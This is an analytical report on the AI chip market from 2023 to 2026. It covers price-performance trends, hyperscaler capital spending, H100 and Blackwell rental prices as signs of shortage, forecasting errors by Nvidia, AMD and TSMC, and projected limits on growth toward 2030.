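The largest uncertainty is the price of an H100. Epoch AI's January table values every H100 and H200 at $25,000, whatever the year. Its later analysis uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025, and these prices better fit the reported shortage of 2023. At those prices, price-performance grew 1.13-fold instead of 1.08-fold in the first comparison, and 1.75-fold instead of 1.62-fold in the second. Spending's share of the growth to the third quarter of 2025 falls from 54% to 47%. The data therefore support an estimate of about half, but are too uncertain to show whether spending or price-performance contributed more.

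Epoch AI's chip counts also depend on prices. If Nvidia gave customers discounts that Epoch AI did not know about, the counts and the estimated gain in price-performance would both be too low.

Epoch AI values a TPU, Google's custom chip, at what Google pays its supplier, which leaves out the profit margin that buyers of Nvidia's chips pay. TPUs were 7% of chip spending in the third quarter of 2025 but 20% of the computing power, so a shift toward them raises average price-performance even if no chip gets cheaper. Valuing TPUs at Nvidia's average cost per H100e in both quarters lowers the gain in price-performance from 1.62-fold to 1.50-fold. Epoch AI plans to include the prices that outside customers such as Anthropic pay for TPUs. Those prices are probably higher than Google's, so adding them could make price-performance appear to get worse.

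Chip prices also leave out servers, cooling and buildings. A gigawatt data center could hold B300s with a combined computing power of about 900,000 H100e if other equipment draws as much power as the chips. Those chips would cost about $15 billion, while S&P Global (2026) puts total capital costs at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. The rest of the cost depends more on power draw than on computing speed, and from the H100 to the B300, power draw per H100e fell less than chip cost per H100e. If non-chip costs are proportional to power draw, moving from an H100 to a B300 increases computing power per dollar of total cost 1.4-fold, compared with 1.5-fold per dollar of chip cost.

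### Comparison with the long-run trend

According to Epoch AI, price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s. For the chips actually bought from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI finds a faster doubling time of 1.7 years, or 49% growth a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, but the average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more computing power than in 2024.

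The estimate of 49% includes Blackwell's 4-bit gains. The average cost per H100e of Nvidia's and Google's chips fell from $25,200 in the third quarter of 2023 to $13,600 two years later. Price-performance therefore grew 1.85-fold, equivalent to doubling every 2.2 years. Using the higher early prices for the H100 shortens the doubling time to 1.9 years. Both rates are somewhat faster than the trend of doubling every 2.5 years, which would have produced a 1.74-fold gain.

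But those two years include the whole jump to Blackwell and only part of the flat period that followed. If price-performance did not improve between the third quarter of 2025 and mid-2026, the doubling time since 2023 had lengthened to between 2.6 and 3.1 years. The long-run trend therefore still looks reasonable over a full chip generation, but a forecast based only on the year of the switch would greatly overestimate future improvement.

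Comparisons between individual chips can also mislead because they can include gains that chip designers can't repeat. Nvidia's H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which came out six years earlier, so price-performance doubled every year and a half between them. Part of that gain came from the introduction of tensor cores.

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's v6e TPU, the best value available, bought 3.6 trillion. Most buyers could not get TPUs at Google's price.

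### Chip spending and hyperscaler capex

Forecasters often start from capital expenditure (capex), because the hyperscalers announce their plans in advance. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that the five largest together spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Their capex grew 72% a year (90% interval of 66% to 78%) from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, to the end of 2025.

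Companies define capex differently, so totals vary between sources. For example, Microsoft counts equipment it acquires through finance leases, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports only cash payments. Epoch AI therefore built its series from regulatory filings, adding new finance leases to cash spending on property and equipment for every company.

Spending plans for 2026 have risen repeatedly. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) tracks the four largest spenders, leaving out Oracle. Their combined plans started at a little over $640 billion, rose to between $695 billion and $725 billion, and reached $735 billion to $750 billion by July. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) cites a similar Financial Times figure of $745 billion. The financial data company FactSet (2026) gives a lower figure of over $690 billion, partly because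 its Microsoft figure leaves out items such as finance leases.

Simple extrapolation predicted these plans better than the companies' own early guidance. Epoch AI calculated that the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 if its trend continued, but noted that company statements and analysts' projections implied slower growth. By July, four of the companies together planned to spend within 5% of that amount.

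Capex and chip spending do not always grow at the same rate. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the four companies' capex at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, an increase of 66%. Worldwide chip spending rose by a similar 63% in 2025, but it had tripled in 2024. If capex grew at the trend rate of 72% in 2024, it would have been about $146 billion in 2023, and chip spending would have risen from 27% of the four companies' capex to 48% in a single year. A forecaster who predicted capex perfectly but assumed a constant ratio would then have missed nearly half of the chip spending in 2024.

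The ratio compares different groups of buyers, so it is not the share of hyperscaler budgets spent on chips. If the five hyperscalers' share of chip spending in 2025 was close to their 71% share of AI computing power, chips accounted for roughly a third of their capex. The rest went to servers, networks, buildings and projects unrelated to AI. The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would fund AI infrastructure of all kinds, according to Silicon Canals.

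Chip spending probably outgrew capex again in 2026. At the 2025 ratio of 47%, planned capex of about $740 billion would correspond to $350 billion of chip spending. But Nvidia's data-center revenue, used here as a substitute for total chip spending, was already $272 billion in its first three fiscal quarters. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about $380 billion. At the first-half average cost of around $14,300 per H100e, that would buy 27 million H100e, compared with 24 million at the 2025 ratio.

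## Rental prices and waiting times as signs of shortage

Prices help to show whether factories or buyers limited growth. Sales figures alone can't, since every chip sold had both a maker and a buyer. If price and quantity both rise, demand has grown faster than supply. If the price rises while output falls short of plan, supply is holding growth back. If the price falls while output rises, supply is catching up. Demand can also outgrow supply in the same year that factories miss their plans, so the test doesn't always identify a single cause.

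Nvidia's selling prices are mostly secret, so analysts track the hourly price of renting a chip. The H100 is the most useful chip to track because it has been on the market since 2022 and its hardware hasn't changed.

### The rent to expect

Even in a balanced market, an old chip's rent should fall. Computing power per dollar usually improves by about 30% a year. A renter will pay no more for an H100 than the same computation costs on a newer chip, so the H100's rent should fall by about 23% in one year (1 − 1/1.3), 41% in two and 54% in three. In practice it should fall slightly faster, because older chips use more electricity for the same work.

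A constant H100 rent is therefore already a sign of scarcity.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

H100s were scarce in 2023, and large cloud companies ran out of them. By October 2024 rents were falling, according to *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). Latent Space's essay on the collapse of the rental boom, *$2 H100s*, calculated that someone who bought a new H100 server and rented it out nonstop would earn barely 10% a year at $2.85 an hour per chip, and would lose money over five years at less than $1.65.

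The rent for one-year contracts came close to that level a year later. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a low of $1.70 in October 2025, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies. The rent rose above $2 by late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March.

| Date | Type of price | Rent per hour | Expected, starting from October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
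| October 2025 | one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| Late January 2026 | one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | just over $2.00 | $1.59 |
| March 2026 | one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $1.52 |
| March 2026 | spot index (SemiAnalysis) | $2.82 | |
| October 16, 2026 | index of completed rentals | $2.74 | $1.31 |
| October 12–18, 2026 | median advertised rate | $3.53 | |

The March spot figure comes from SemiAnalysis' price tables, and both October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

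In March the one-year rent was 54% above the expected path. By October rent was about twice the expected level, but the change of index exaggerates the gap. SemiAnalysis's spot price was 20% above its contract price in March. If completed rentals in October carried the same premium over contracts, a one-year contract would have cost about $2.28, or 1.7 times the expected rent.

Renewal rates can be compared with earlier rents without mixing price indexes. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. On the expected path, those rents would have fallen by 41% to 54%, so these customers were paying 1.7 to 2.2 times the expected rate.

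New chips also improved less than usual over this period, which should have slowed the fall in rents. But even with no improvement in computing power per dollar since October 2025, the H100's rent would have stayed at $1.70, and the actual March rent was 38% higher. The slower improvement therefore explains at most a quarter of the gap between expected and actual rents, measured on a logarithmic scale.

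### What prices and quantities show together

From late 2024 to October 2025, GPU rental prices fell while sales of computing power more than doubled, which suggests that supply was catching up with demand. SemiAnalysis similarly reports that cloud companies had plenty of GPUs and cut prices to keep them in use, and that most observers expected Hopper rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Packaging and memory were nearly sold out for much of this time, so renters don't necessarily face a shortage when chip production is near capacity.

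After October 2025, rental prices and sales of AI chips rose together, so demand was growing faster than supply. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand to open models, image and video generation, and above all AI agents. Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion.

Supply problems added to the increase. When memory prices jumped in January, server manufacturers raised the price of AI servers by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or canceled new clusters. Google's reduced production plan is also consistent with supply problems, which can raise prices while output falls short.

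Rents for newer chips rose more. CNAS cites Silicon Data's index, which shows the B200's rent rising from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to $5.04 in mid-March. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, also using Silicon Data's figures, reports that B200 spot rents rose another 28% between May and November, while rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and those on 24-month contracts rose 14%. The smaller increases for longer contracts suggest that renters and owners expected the shortage to ease.

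### The fall in November 2026

SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 then fell 10% in November, the first monthly decline on record for most contracts (reported in 凤凰网, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). It attributed the drop to new supply. Nvidia and several cloud companies were bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, was building 3 gigawatts, and a change in US export rules had left about 300 megawatts without tenants.

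Indexes of completed rentals also fell. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, gives figures from the price index company Ornn for late November:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Change from recent peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | $6.53 | −16% |
| B200 | $9.07 | −9% |
| B300 | $10.87 | −24% |

The same article says that SpaceX had cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers paid. Anthropic had decided not to renew about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour.

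In the last week of November, B300 rents fell but H100, H200 and B200 rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networks were getting cheaper, and that rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising steeply. Musk has an interest in high rents because SpaceX rents out GPUs, but the company was also trying to rent GB300s for itself and would consider only chips that were already running.

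Rents in early December were still very high relative to the cost of chips. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) puts the B200 at $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and says an owner could recover the investment in about nine months. At that rent, a B200 would bring in about $59,000 in nine months, well above the roughly $37,000 Nvidia charges for it. One month of falling rents for Nvidia's newest chips is therefore better evidence that the shortage was easing than that it had ended.

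### Waiting times

A seller who doesn't want to raise prices can make customers wait instead, so waiting times can reveal a shortage that prices miss.

In 2023, customers who could not get H100s from their usual cloud company turned to smaller providers. Waiting times probably shortened in 2024, as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity and rental prices fell. For most of 2025, renters could choose among providers with spare GPUs.

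SemiAnalysis reported that by March 2026 it was nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. When its analysts looked for just 64 Hopper GPUs, half the providers they asked had none. New Blackwell clusters would not be ready until June or July, a wait of two to four months, and customers had already booked all the capacity coming online before August or September. IntuitionLabs cites waits of three to seven months that spring for Nvidia's Blackwell PRO cards, which are less powerful than the B200.

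In early December, a customer could book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. The wait was still two to three months, but according to SemiAnalysis, buyers could by then negotiate over price, which few could do in the spring.

Waits are much longer at the start of the supply chain. CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028 and that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. Renters' waits can shrink within months when a few large data centers open, but chip manufacturing responds much more slowly to a price increase.

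### How reliable the evidence is

Rental prices come from a small part of the market. The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power and use much of it themselves or lease it for years at a time. According to SemiAnalysis, nearly all new capacity for most of 2026 went into five-year contracts, and the scarcity of short-term deals distorted prices. Providers also change their advertised on-demand prices only occasionally, so the share of on-demand GPUs in use is a better guide to demand for them.

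The indexes also disagree, which makes the level of rents in 2026 much less certain than their direction. Ornn's H200 price of $6.53 is 2.4 times the H100 price in October, although the two chips have the same rated speed. The H200's larger memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ornn also shows a 40% rise in B200 rents over the three months to early December, while SemiAnalysis shows only a modest rise.

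Long contracts can hide a shortage almost completely. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares yearly revenue per megawatt for contracts of different lengths. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s, which allows a rough conversion from revenue per megawatt to hourly rents.

| Contract length | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per GB300 per hour |
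| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $2.30 to $4.45 |

Some of the difference is normal, because a five-year price has to allow for falling rents. If the rent started at $9.50 and fell 23% a year, it would average about $5.30 over five years, which is still more than the five-year contracts pay. Customers may have signed some of them before rents rose, and owners accept a lower price for steady income they can borrow against. But the low prices suggest that few in the industry expected the shortage of 2026 to last.

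Some of the apparent demand may be hoarding. During the Covid-19 chip shortage, customers placed duplicate orders to secure enough supply, and CNAS says that manufacturers who treated those orders as real demand built too much capacity. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make, a figure that may include duplicate orders. Rents are harder to inflate because renters have to pay them. Still, SemiAnalysis found that customers were holding on to GPUs for fear of not getting them back, and that cloud companies were buying early to avoid higher prices. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some startups were quietly looking for tenants by December. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the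 preceding weeks.

Better software increases the revenue from an old chip, because the same H100 can produce more tokens or run a more capable model. Its rental price can therefore rise even if the supply of chips doesn't fall. But if factories could easily make more chips, the higher revenue would attract new supply until rents fell back to the cost of providing the chips. So even though software can explain why demand grew, rents could stay high only because supply was slow to follow.

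### Is demand for tokens outrunning capacity?

In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI compared demand for tokens with the number the world's chips could produce. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes their analysis as commentary that gives their own views.

The estimate assumes that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, was running Kimi K2.6. It adjusts the chips' theoretical speeds to match 111 real tests. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. At those speeds, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

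Emberson and Sevilla had several rough indicators of demand. One outside estimate put worldwide AI use at about 5 billion tokens per second, including prompts. Both this figure and Google's own count had grown about tenfold in a year. Emberson and Sevilla also estimated that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if they all used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple.

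If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, as Emberson and Sevilla expected, demand gains on capacity by a factor of 2.9 a year. When demand would overtake capacity depends on which estimate of demand is right:

- At nine tokens processed for each one of output, worldwide use comes to about 0.56 billion output tokens per second. Capacity for such short requests was 36 times as high, so demand would take more than three years to catch up.
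- The highest estimate for software engineers is two-thirds of the capacity for 25,000-token prompts, so demand would catch up in about five months.
- For 128,000-token prompts, that estimate is already eight times capacity.

If the demand estimate is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by about two years. Companies also need many of their chips for research and training, and if only half were available for users, the date would come about eight months earlier. Epoch AI later found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would push the date back.

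Emberson and Sevilla predicted that a crunch would raise the price of tokens from large models and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. Prices have not clearly risen as predicted. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged during 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. AI use surged, but spending growth slowed sharply.

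The price-and-quantity test indicates that the supply of tokens was catching up with demand even while the chips that produce them were scarce. More efficient models and software can explain this, because they let each chip produce more tokens. But the price war makes token prices a weaker signal, because companies competing for customers may sell below cost. Companies can also ration use without raising prices, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it tightened its peak-hour limits.

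## Whether supply fell short or demand was underestimated

Most forecasts of AI chip output were too low, yet for much of the period buyers wanted more chips than they could get. There are three competing explanations.

One explanation is that factories grew about as fast as they could. Epoch AI writes that chip production expands only as fast as the slowest link in the supply chain. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a manufacturing technology, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. If this explanation is right, better forecasts of demand would have changed output very little.

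Another explanation is that almost everyone underestimated how much buyers would spend. According to CNAS, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2025 that the company kept building for what it thought was an aggressive assumption about demand, then finding that demand was even higher. On this view, anyone who had known how much buyers would spend could have predicted output fairly well.

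CNAS combines the two explanations. Factories take years to build, so the supply of chips in 2026 depends on what a few cautious manufacturers invested several years earlier, when they expected less demand. In the market for ordinary server processors, for example, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said supply had been tight in the first half of 2026 "because much of this demand was unforecast", according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* (2026).

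### How far companies raised their forecasts

The best-known surprise came on May 24, 2023, when Nvidia (2023) forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for the next quarter. According to Fortune's *The ‘jaw dropping’ guidance heard around the world* (2023), analysts had expected $7.2 billion, almost the same as the $7.19 billion Nvidia had just reported.

| Date of Nvidia's forecast | Next quarter's revenue | Analysts' expectation | Difference |
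| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | $11.0 billion | $7.2 billion | 53% |
| August 2023 | $16 billion | $12.5 billion | 28% |
| May 2024 | $28 billion | $26.8 billion | 4% |

The August figures come from King (2023) and the 2024 figures from Fortune (2024). Analysts had nearly caught up within a year, but only in predicting the next three months, which is much easier than predicting demand in the year a new factory opens. Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue grew more than 17-fold in three years, from $4.28 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $75.2 billion.

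AMD's estimates of the market for data-center AI chips extend further into the future. The last two columns below show the market size each estimate implied for 2025 and 2027, calculated from the growth rate AMD gave with it.

| Date | AMD's estimate | Growth per year | Implied for 2025 | Implied for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | 50% | $68 billion | $150 billion |
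| December 2023 | over $400 billion in 2027 | over 70% | $138 billion | $400 billion |
| October 2024 | $500 billion in 2028 | 60% | $122 billion | $310 billion |
| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion in 2030 | over 45% | $200 billion | $440 billion |

insideHPC (2023) reported the first estimate and The Next Platform (2023) the second. Zuhair, in *AMD’s CEO Lisa Su Believes AI Data Center Accelerator Market Will Scale*, reported the third, and the fourth is from slides by AMD (2026).

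Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips in 2025 at $196 billion. AMD's first estimate implied about a third of that amount for 2025, and its second implied about 70%. The second estimate itself was 2.7 times the first. About half of that increase (on a logarithmic scale) came from a higher starting level in 2023, and the rest came from faster expected growth. Even the faster rate was far below the actual growth in spending, which was about 124% a year from 2023 to 2025.

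AMD sells these chips and has reason to describe the market as large, so its low early figures are strong evidence that the industry underestimated demand. The Next Platform's estimate was even lower. It started from a forecast by the research firm IDC that the whole server market would be a little under $200 billion in 2027, and concluded that AI chips should account for only about $50 billion of that.

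AMD's October 2024 estimate implied a smaller market in 2027 than Su had forecast ten months earlier. But in July 2026 she said that $500 billion for 2028 "looks conservative", according to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026). The new $1.4 trillion estimate implies about $640 billion for 2028. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition, since S&P Global (2026) describes the new estimate as covering both accelerators and systems.

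In between, AMD (2025) announced a strategy for a "$1 trillion compute market". Semafor's *AMD CEO sees chip market reaching $1 trillion by 2030* (2025) explains that this figure includes ordinary processors and networking chips, so it doesn't belong in the table. Adding the $220 billion that AMD now expects for server processors to its $1.4 trillion forecast gives a roughly comparable total of $1.6 trillion, about 60% more than it forecast eight months earlier.

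TSMC's forecasts matter most for supply because it uses them to decide how much capacity to build. It had forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-40s percentage each year. In October 2025 Wei said growth was "a little bit better than that", according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In January 2026 the company raised the forecast to the mid-to-high 50s for 2024 to 2029, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By July it expected even faster growth but gave no number, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

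Over five years, revenue grows 6.4-fold at 45% a year and 9.5-fold at 57%. The January revision alone therefore raised expected AI revenue in 2029 by about half. It came far too late for anyone to build new factories for 2026.

### Why suppliers held back

CNAS finds that TSMC and the major memory makers had lower capital expenditure in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the surge in AI spending after ChatGPT. TSMC's own statements support this finding for its part. It spent $101 billion in the three years to 2025 and $167 billion in the five years to 2025, which leaves $66 billion for 2021 and 2022.

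| Year | TSMC's capex | World spending on AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 and 2022 | $33 billion a year on average | |
| 2023 | $30 billion | $39 billion |
| 2024 | $30 billion | $120 billion |
| 2025 | $41 billion | $196 billion |
| 2026 | $60 billion to $64 billion (planned) | about $380 billion |

Spending on AI chips tripled in 2024, while TSMC's capex did not grow. TSMC makes many other chips, and AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its revenue even in 2025, so its capex should not be expected to rise at the same rate as AI chip spending. TSMC also still had spare 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025, which made low investment in 2024 look reasonable at the time.

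Suppliers have also said they fear building too much. Wei said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it", and warned that careless expansion would be a disaster for TSMC. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with long records of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Memory makers have more reason to worry, since repeated gluts have reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. They cut investment in 2023 and 2024 because they were losing money on memory.

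A supplier can underbuild even if its forecast is sound. Suppose it thinks demand is equally likely to double or stay flat, and a new factory would cost $50 billion. The factory would earn $90 billion if demand doubles and nothing otherwise. Its expected return is $45 billion, less than its cost, so the supplier doesn't build. A customer that would earn $300 billion from the extra chips if demand doubles would want the factory built, because its expected earnings of $150 billion exceed the factory's cost.

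Real suppliers and customers have a similar conflict. TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators in 2025 was about $22 billion, or 11% of what buyers spent on AI chips. TSMC pays for a factory that sits idle, but its customers and the AI developers lose most of the income from chips it doesn't make. Customers can resolve this conflict by taking on some of the risk. Epoch AI reports that some have offered to pay for SK Hynix's lithography machines as well as its production lines.

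Even once demand is clear, supply can grow only so fast because a new factory takes two to four years to build (t.media quotes Wei as saying two to three). CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity. The refusals may be weak evidence of TSMC's willingness to invest, since no decision made in early 2026 could have produced a new factory that year.

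TSMC is now spending much more. In July it planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion, well above the $53.6 billion that analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it works with toolmakers well in advance. If he is right, output several years from now depends mainly on what TSMC chooses to spend today, which would count against the view that factories have grown as fast as they can.

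### The evidence year by year

In 2023, analysts underestimated demand for AI chips, and a shortage of packaging kept buyers from getting all the chips they wanted. H100s were scarce even as sales surged, so demand was growing faster than supply. Output could still rise quickly because much of the chip industry was in a slump. Nvidia's gaming revenue was down 38% from a year earlier, and memory makers had more capacity than they could profitably use. Nvidia noticed the surge in January, according to Huang, and placed additional orders for the second half of the year.

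By late 2024 chip rental prices were falling and supply had begun to catch up. AMD's December 2023 estimate implied a market of about $81 billion in 2024, but buyers spent $120 billion. The error was again mostly about demand, because factories filled the unexpected orders at roughly the same price per unit of computing power. Electric power was also a limit in 2024 and 2025, and companies that expected to run short of it had less reason to order chips.

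The 2025 error was different because a limit on supply can't explain it. Supply was growing faster than demand until October, and Dean's supply forecast for *AI 2027*, which relied on suppliers' plans, was too low because factories produced more silicon than he expected.

In 2026, demand again exceeded expectations, and this time factories had much less spare capacity. Chip rents rose, though those for Nvidia's newest chips dipped in November. Analysts cut their forecast for Google's chips, and TSMC raised its revenue growth forecast from close to 30% to slightly above 40%. According to CNAS, Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

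The 2026 shortage is the best evidence for CNAS's combined explanation. Factories take two to four years to build, so a new factory had to be started between 2022 and 2024 to produce chips in 2026. AMD's estimates from 2023 and 2024 implied a market of $100 billion to $235 billion in 2026, but buyers spent about $380 billion. Even a supplier that believed the highest estimate would have planned for only about 60% of that.

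This explanation fits memory and logic wafers better than packaging. TSMC has nearly doubled its packaging capacity each year, so a packaging shortage in 2026 reflects more recent decisions. The explanation is incomplete even for wafers, because TSMC would also have had to foresee the growth in demand from phones, computers and ordinary server processors.

### Why output beat forecasts but disappointed buyers

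Output exceeded early forecasts mainly because buyers spent far more than forecasters expected. Output could rise this much because the supply chain was more flexible than it looked, and not all suppliers were at their limits in 2023. AI chip designers outbid phone makers for wafers, memory makers switched production to HBM, and TSMC expanded packaging faster than it had announced.

Output stayed below what buyers wanted because this flexibility ran out before the new factories were ready. Dean's forecasts for 2026 give a rough idea of how much extra output the extra spending produced. Data center spending was on course for nearly $1 trillion a year, 67% above his forecast of $600 billion, but chip sales will probably be only about 20% above his forecast. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the unexpected spending led to unexpected computing power. The share would be about half if full-year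 spending is $850 billion.

The rest went partly to higher costs, such as memory, and partly to buildings and power equipment for chips that will arrive later. The calculation can't separate these, so it doesn't measure the effect of the chip shortage alone. But it shows why a forecaster can badly underestimate demand and still come fairly close on the number of chips.

### Whether financing inflated demand

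Some critics doubt that the demand was real. An AI developer may buy chips with borrowed money, or with money invested by the company that sells or rents them to it. The second arrangement is circular, since the supplier's investment comes back as revenue. Constellation Research's *TSMC* (2026) notes concerns about debt, overcapacity and whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their spending promises. If investors stopped providing money, orders could fall quickly, and forecasters who in 2023 expected less demand might prove right about what users would pay for.

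The best reply is that customers are using the chips and paying for the results. AMD's slides show that monthly token use rose 158-fold in two years. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion by April 2026, according to CNAS, even though the company was rationing use. Wei has tried to check demand independently of the chip designers that place orders with TSMC. He said in January 2026 that cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity, although they too have an interest in TSMC building enough.

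Heavy use doesn't prove that the chips will earn back their cost. Developers can sell tokens below cost, and Anthropic's $30 billion in revenue is only about 8% of what the world will spend on AI chips in 2026. If chips last five years, users would have to pay about $76 billion a year to cover the 2026 purchases alone, before electricity, buildings and staff. But many other companies earn money from these chips, so Anthropic's revenue is only part of the return.

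How buyers paid for their chips makes little difference in explaining past output. Factories had to make the chips whether the money came from profits, loans or a supplier's investment, and a forecaster who overlooked this spending would have underestimated sales. Financing matters more for judging whether suppliers invested enough in 2023 and 2024. They invested too little if AI revenue keeps growing, but if funding collapses before their new factories open, their caution will have kept them from building even more unneeded capacity.

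## Projected slowing of growth towards and after 2030

Most forecasters expect sales of AI computing power, which have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, to grow more slowly by 2030. Their main reason is that part of the recent growth came from moving wafers, memory and company cash from other uses to AI. Once AI uses most of a resource, production of AI chips can grow only as fast as the supply of that resource.

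### Growth from a larger share

AI's use of a resource is the total supply multiplied by AI's share. If AI's share of wafers rises from 12% to 60%, AI chip designers get five times as many wafers even if total production stays the same. The share cannot then rise fivefold again, because it cannot exceed 100%.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. Suppose their wafer use doubles every year from that level while total leading-edge capacity grows 15% a year, the rate Dean assumed for *AI 2027*.

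| Year | Wafers for AI | Total capacity | AI's share | Left for other uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 100 | 12% | 88 |
| 1 | 24 | 115 | 21% | 91 |
| 2 | 48 | 132 | 36% | 84 |
| 3 | 96 | 152 | 63% | 56 |
| 4 | 192 | 175 | 110% | none |

Makers of phones and computers lose few wafers in the first two years, because new capacity covers most of AI's extra demand. In the third year they lose a third of their wafers, and in the fourth AI would need more wafers than the factories can make. After that, the supply of wafers for AI chips can grow by at most 15% a year. If designers get 1.35 times as much computing power from the same silicon each year, annual growth in H100 equivalents (H100e) falls from 2.7-fold to 1.55-fold.

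Other assumptions move the date by a year or two. AI's share reaches 100% after 3.8 years in the example, but after 4.9 years if capacity grows 30% a year, and after 5.9 years if AI's use grows 65% a year instead of doubling. Raising the starting share to 24%, to allow for the networking chips and ordinary processors in AI data centers, brings the date forward by 1.3 years. The actual slowdown would start before AI's share reached 100%, since other buyers will pay a lot to keep some of their wafers. If the share can't exceed 50%, the slowdown starts after 2.6 years.

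Capacity growth of 15% now looks low. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports that ASML plans to raise its output of lithography machines by about 30% in 2027. But new machines add to a large installed base. If a year's output equals 15% of that base, making 30% more machines raises the base's growth only to about 20%. *KI-boomen skaper kapasitetsproblemer* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that even with this expansion, ASML does not expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

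### Company cash

Hyperscalers have also devoted a growing share of their cash to data centers. Epoch AI compared the five companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. From the second quarter of 2023 to early 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex was roughly 35% of operating cash flow at the start of the period and would reach 100% around the third quarter of 2026. About 60% of the growth in capex, on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from the companies spending a larger share of their cash.

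Capex overtook operating cash flow roughly when projected, in the second quarter of 2026 according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $25 billion more on capex than their operations brought in, according to 中财网. Their cash capex had risen 108% in a year, while their operating cash flow had risen only 10%.

The companies can keep spending beyond this point because they are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*). Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a new class of shares it could sell (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

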